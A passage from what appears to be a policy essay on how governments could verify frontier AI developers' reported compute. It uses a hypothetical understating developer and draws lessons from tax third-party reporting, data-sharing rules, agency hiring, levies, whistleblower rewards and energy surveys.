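Redaction is also disputed. Amodei would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Edwards thinks redaction decisions will be political and commercial whatever the rule is. For a compute count, the auditor could send the full report to a regulator and publish only whether the total was correct. Larkfield could then protect its trade secrets without deciding what the regulator could see.

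Developers also have reason to worry about auditors' security. Attackers stole a key to public AI models from METR earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An auditor holding several developers' training logs would be a more attractive target than any one developer, so it would need security close to theirs.

The shortage of auditors may be harder to solve. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Many of the people who could do this already work for developers, or soon will. Ziosi and 12 colleagues wrote the November 2026 study of California's law. By the time it came out, one of the 13 had moved to Anthropic and one of the study's advisers had moved to OpenAI. Another of the 13 had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, so governments sometimes benefit from these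 moves too.

Checking a developer's compute count takes fewer people than testing its models for every kind of danger. Suppose an audit team has ten engineers and accountants, who each cost $500,000 a year. One team for each of six developers would cost $30 million a year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest. The engineers would need to understand cluster logs and utilisation, but not how to find dangerous capabilities in a new model.

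Auditors would need a rule for what to count. If Larkfield could choose both the rule and the auditor, it could leave out abandoned runs and get an honest report of a misleadingly low total. The state would have to set the rule and decide what happens when a developer breaks it. The state should also choose the auditor and control the payment, as in Gujarat. The EU already has part of this arrangement, because the Commission can appoint the outside experts who evaluate a model. In existing American schemes, the developer usually makes that choice.

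## How could a state build the capacity it lacks?

Besides rules for an audit, a state needs records it can compare and staff who can interpret them. Tax, financial and energy authorities have had to build both, and some of their methods are cheap enough to copy for audits of computing power.

### A record that starts with the project

A regulator could require developers to keep compute records in a standard form from the start of each project. Developers would give each project a number and record its purpose, type of chip, accelerator-hours and cost. Their finance departments would put the same number on each payment to the cloud company. Every quarter, developers would check that the recorded costs matched their financial ledgers.

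Larkfield's ledger would show $140 million paid for 70 million accelerator-hours at $2 each. If Larkfield reported only 50 million hours on its form, that would account for $100 million, and it would have to say which project used the other $40 million. It could invent a project, but that would mean falsifying the records behind its accounts, which can be a crime for a company listed in the United States.

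The Interstate Commerce Commission introduced standard railroad accounts about a year after Congress gave it the power to do so. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers already includes a template with fields for training time and total compute, but the template does not connect those figures to costs.

The IRS's records of its own AI projects show why an early start matters. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 43 projects that began before August 2022 but did not enter the agency's internal inventory until 2023 or later. IRS officials also had trouble working out what AI cost, because several projects shared computing platforms. Their estimates left out some staff costs that could have added more than 30%.

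The form could group every job below 10,000 accelerator-hours, or about $20,000, on a single line, since developers may object to listing their researchers' thousands of small experiments separately.

### Reports from suppliers

American employers send the government a copy of each worker's wage statement, and software compares it with the worker's tax return. The IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) estimates how much income people misreport when the government receives such reports and when it doesn't.

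| What the IRS receives | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|
| Reports from others, with tax withheld from the payments | 1% |
| Reports from others, without withholding | 6% |
| Few or no reports | 55% |

The estimates cover individuals, not companies, from 2014 to 2016. Third-party reporting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since people who run their own businesses can take cash and exaggerate expenses in ways that employees can't. But a gap between 6% and 55% is hard to attribute entirely to the type of work.

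*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies identify their largest AI customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. A matching scheme would go further and require a report on every large customer. Software would then compare Bastion's 70 million hours with Larkfield's 50 million and flag the difference. For developers that own their chips, manufacturers could report deliveries instead.

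Congress did something similar for card payments. A 2008 law required payment companies to report merchants' sales, starting with sales made in 2011. In 2021 Congress lowered the reporting threshold to $600 a year, which would have covered many people with small side businesses. The IRS postponed the change repeatedly, and in 2025 Congress restored the old threshold of $20,000 and 200 transactions. A government would be wise to start a compute scheme with a few very large customers.

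Some businesses also adapted to card reporting by offsetting the higher sales they reported with higher expenses, which no third party reported. Larkfield could likewise accept Bastion's figure but claim that it had used 20 million hours to serve customers. An auditor would have to check that claim against the job logs.

### What may agencies tell each other?

An IRS auditor who saw Larkfield's cloud bills generally could not send them to BIS. Congress could add a narrow exception under which BIS would send the IRS a company's declared hours and the IRS would say only whether its records were consistent with them.

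Government agencies already share some data in this way. According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters file shipment details in one system that BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officials can all use for enforcement but the public can't see. Tax law also lets the IRS give the Census Bureau some data for statistics.

The usual argument for tax secrecy is weaker for compute. The argument is that people report more honestly if they trust the tax authority not to pass on what they say. But Larkfield wants to deduct the cost of all 70 million hours, so it would lose money by hiding any of them from the IRS.

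A company can also consent to disclosure, as borrowers do when they let a lender check their tax records. This would need no new law. Larkfield would presumably refuse, but its refusal would stand out if every other frontier developer agreed.

### Hiring people who can read the records

The UK AI Security Institute grew to about 250 staff in roughly two years, which shows how quickly a government can hire when it relaxes its normal rules. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy let it work like "great startups within government". The institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. The EU AI Office, by contrast, is under informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities.

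American agencies already have some of the tools they need. The SEC has had its own pay scale since 2002. Under a 1970 law, agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profits for up to two years, with a possible extension. The IRS also had a special power to hire data scientists quickly, but GAO found that a hiring freeze had stopped the agency from using it.

Agencies can also buy expertise for a single case. In 2014 the IRS hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to help audit Microsoft, for about $2.2 million. Microsoft objected to private lawyers taking part in a government investigation. In 2019 Congress barred outside contractors from questioning witnesses under oath for the IRS, but let them continue to give expert advice. The same division of work would suit a compute audit, with hired engineers interpreting the logs and officials questioning the company.

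An engineer on loan from a developer might go easy on a former or future employer. The agency could keep such engineers off cases involving those companies, or borrow mainly from universities. Even a special pay scale won't match the millions some developers pay, but an agency checking half a dozen compute counts needs only dozens of specialists.

### Charging the companies

A levy would make developers pay for their own supervision. The EU already charges very large online platforms this kind of fee under the Digital Services Act. The Commission named the first of these platforms in April 2023 and set their first fees that November, at a total of about €45 million.

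That levy would be a poor way to charge AI developers, because the law caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a company with no profit pays nothing. Anthropic reported a net loss for the first nine months of 2026 and would have owed nothing on those results. A levy of 0.1% on its $33.2 billion of revenue would have raised $33 million, more than the estimated $30 million a year for ten-person audit teams at six developers. Revenue is also a better basis than compute, since a fee on reported compute would give developers another reason to understate it.

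Meta and TikTok challenged their fees and won in September 2025. The EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had set out its method for calculating the fees in the wrong kind of legal act, but let the fees stand temporarily while the Commission corrected the mistake. A legislature could avoid that dispute by putting the formula in the law itself.

Critics of levies worry that a regulator will become too friendly with the companies that fund it. A compulsory fee reduces that risk because a company can't withhold it after a bad report. But the fee doesn't protect the regulator from politicians. The PCAOB's budget fell for 2026 even though companies and brokers pay for it.

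### Paying people to come forward

Larkfield's engineers would be among the few people who knew about the missing hours. Since 2010, US law has let the SEC pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. The SEC made its first award in 2012 and had paid more than $2 billion by 2024.

The EU AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for tips in November 2025. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act. The law covers suppliers' staff, so it could protect a Bastion employee who reported Larkfield, but it offers no reward for reporting.

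California's SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects employees who report violations to state or federal authorities, but only if their job involves managing serious safety risks. An engineer who schedules computing jobs might not qualify, though the state's general whistleblower law would probably help.

A reward tied to fines would be worth much more in Europe than in California. If a regulator fined Larkfield the maximum and paid the whistleblower 10%, the reward would be about $12 million under the AI Act and $100,000 for a single violation of SB 53. An engineer would be unlikely to risk losing a well-paid job for $100,000.

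Companies complain that rewards encourage weak accusations and discourage employees from reporting problems internally. The SEC pays only when a tip leads to a successful case. If an employee reports a problem internally first and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report.

### Software that reads the bills

Software could extract hours and dates from cloud bills, contracts and job logs, then flag any that don't match. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS build an online platform where companies upload export documents for language models to review.

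The IRS has used AI in this way for years. In June 2025 it had 43 AI projects for tax compliance and fraud detection, and 18 of them were in operation. The software typically gives each case a risk score, and an official decides whether to investigate. The two units most involved in AI spent over $58 million on it in the 2024 fiscal year.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would help make up for the IRS's staff losses, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says*. But GAO reports that those losses included 63 employees who supported AI work in the IRS's research unit, about 10% of the unit's staff. The chief technology officer's AI team lost half its people and paused or stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects.

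One official said the IRS might not use a model for choosing which tax returns to audit, because it might have no one to do the audits. Fewer audits would also produce less data for training later models.

Compute audits would involve far fewer documents, so the software could be simpler and cheaper. It would still make mistakes, and an agency might end up using Anthropic's model to audit Anthropic. The agency could run a second company's model on the same documents and have people check a random sample of those that neither model flagged.

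### Energy surveys as a cheap cross-check

On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centres with at least one megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 replies, which would cost respondents about $1.16 million a year in total. Each reply would take less than nine hours and cost about $830.

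EIA took some time to get this far. In 2024 it began surveying cryptocurrency miners under emergency powers, but the survey stopped after two companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters. In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot surveys aimed at 196 companies. In late November, Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots. EIA told senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), but its November notice does not settle whether companies will have to answer.

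Texas's experience suggests that could matter a great deal. In spring 2026 the state ran a voluntary survey of data centres' energy and water use. It received answers for 92 of the 582 facilities operating or planned, less than 16%, according to SAN's *After silence from data centers, Texas asks again for water use numbers*.

Later that year the governor ordered an audit and paused grid approvals for large new projects until it was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports that 461 projects had to answer more than 250 questions, including some on finances and ownership, and attest that their answers were accurate. This time 95% replied, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The two surveys covered different groups, so their response rates are not strictly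 comparable, but companies that needed a grid connection had a strong reason to answer.

A legal duty to report may achieve less without such pressure. Since 2024, the EU has required data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use, but only around a third of eligible sites are thought to have filed in the first round.

An annual energy total is a weak check on a compute count. Larkfield's site would use about 263 million kilowatt-hours a year at full power, and the undeclared training would account for only 30 million. Monthly figures would be more useful, because an auditor could compare them with the dates of declared training runs.

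EIA would also collect the answers under a 2018 law that restricts them to statistical use, so it could publish national totals but not give Larkfield's answer to a safety regulator. Reports from utilities may be more useful. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that federal energy regulators approved a plan for utilities to report customers that use 50 megawatts or more. Larkfield's site would be too small to be included.

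### Do audits pay for themselves?

Tax audits of wealthy people return far more than they cost. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) combined the IRS's internal cost records with the results of individual audits for tax years 2010 to 2014. Each dollar spent on audits initially raised an average of $2.17, and about $3.20 when the taxpayer was between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income.

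Using audits that the IRS had assigned at random, Boning and colleagues found that people paid more tax in the years after an audit, and that this extra tax was at least three times what the audit itself brought in. If that held for the $3.20 raised directly, the later revenue would be at least $9.60 and the total at least $12.80. For everyone above the 90th percentile, they estimate a total of more than $12 for each extra dollar spent.

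These audits were of individuals, so the figures aren't a guide to the return from auditing a multinational with a large legal team. An audit of a compute count would raise no tax, and any fines would be incidental. The effect on taxpayers' later behaviour is more relevant. If developers respond as taxpayers do, a regulator could improve several years of reports by auditing a single report.

High returns have not protected the IRS's funding. Congress gave it $79.4 billion in August 2022, to spend through fiscal year 2031, but later laws cancelled or blocked about two-thirds of that, leaving $25.9 billion. The agency grew from roughly 80,000 employees in 2022 to about 100,000 in January 2025, then lost 28% of them within a year, so it is now probably smaller than before the money arrived.

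Lost funding only partly explains the IRS's decline. Many employees also left through the administration's resignation programme or lost their jobs in its cuts. In March 2026 the IRS was still under a hiring freeze, so more money alone would not have rebuilt it. Johnson adds in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS has delayed estimates that would help show how the cuts affected compliance.

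### A target for hackers and a burden on small firms?

A central record of compute could reveal unannounced models to competitors and the locations of data centres to attackers. Texas developers seem worried about revealing where their sites are. By 3 December only six projects had agreed to let the state publish their answers, and the grid operator responded by asking for each site's county instead of its coordinates.

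The regulator needs only company names, hours, chip types and dates to match Bastion's report with Larkfield's. It could keep inspection addresses in a separate system. Combining every developer's figures would still create a more valuable target for attackers than any one cloud company's records, and an agency that can't secure the combined data shouldn't collect it.

The burden on small firms depends on the reporting threshold. If cloud companies reported only customers that used more than 1 million accelerator-hours a year, a start-up paying $2 an hour could spend $2 million with a provider before appearing in a report. On chips like Larkfield's, at 40% utilisation, 1 million hours supply 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that wanted to hide a run of that size would have to divide it among at least seven providers, which would be slow and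 awkward.

### What needs a new law?

| Measure | What existing law allows | What would need new law |
|---|---|---|
| Standard compute form | BIS can put it in a survey; the EU AI Office can request the records | Serious American fines for ignoring it |
| Supplier reports | BIS can survey American cloud companies and chipmakers | A general EU duty on suppliers to report customers' compute |
| Data sharing | Sharing with the company's consent | Exceptions to tax and statistical secrecy |
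| Recruitment | Secondments, outside experts and existing special pay | New pay scales at agencies without them |
| Levy | None for compute audits | The levy itself |
| Whistleblowers | Tip channels, and protection in the EU and California | Rewards for exposing false compute counts |
| Automated review | Use on records an agency already holds | Nothing, unless it needs new records |
| Energy surveys | EIA can run a mandatory survey once it has approval | Use of individual answers by a safety regulator |

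Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that Congress should create a new expert agency instead of stretching laws written for other purposes. They have a good case in the long run, since the Defense Production Act was not designed to check AI developers and its fines are trivial for them. A new agency need not take many years to start work. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in July 2002, and it began limited inspections of the four largest audit firms in 2003.

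But Congress has not created such an agency, and BIS can act sooner. It sent out its 2024 survey about three months after President Biden's order. If BIS sent one form to frontier developers and another to their cloud companies, it could compare Larkfield's 50 million hours with Bastion's 70 million.
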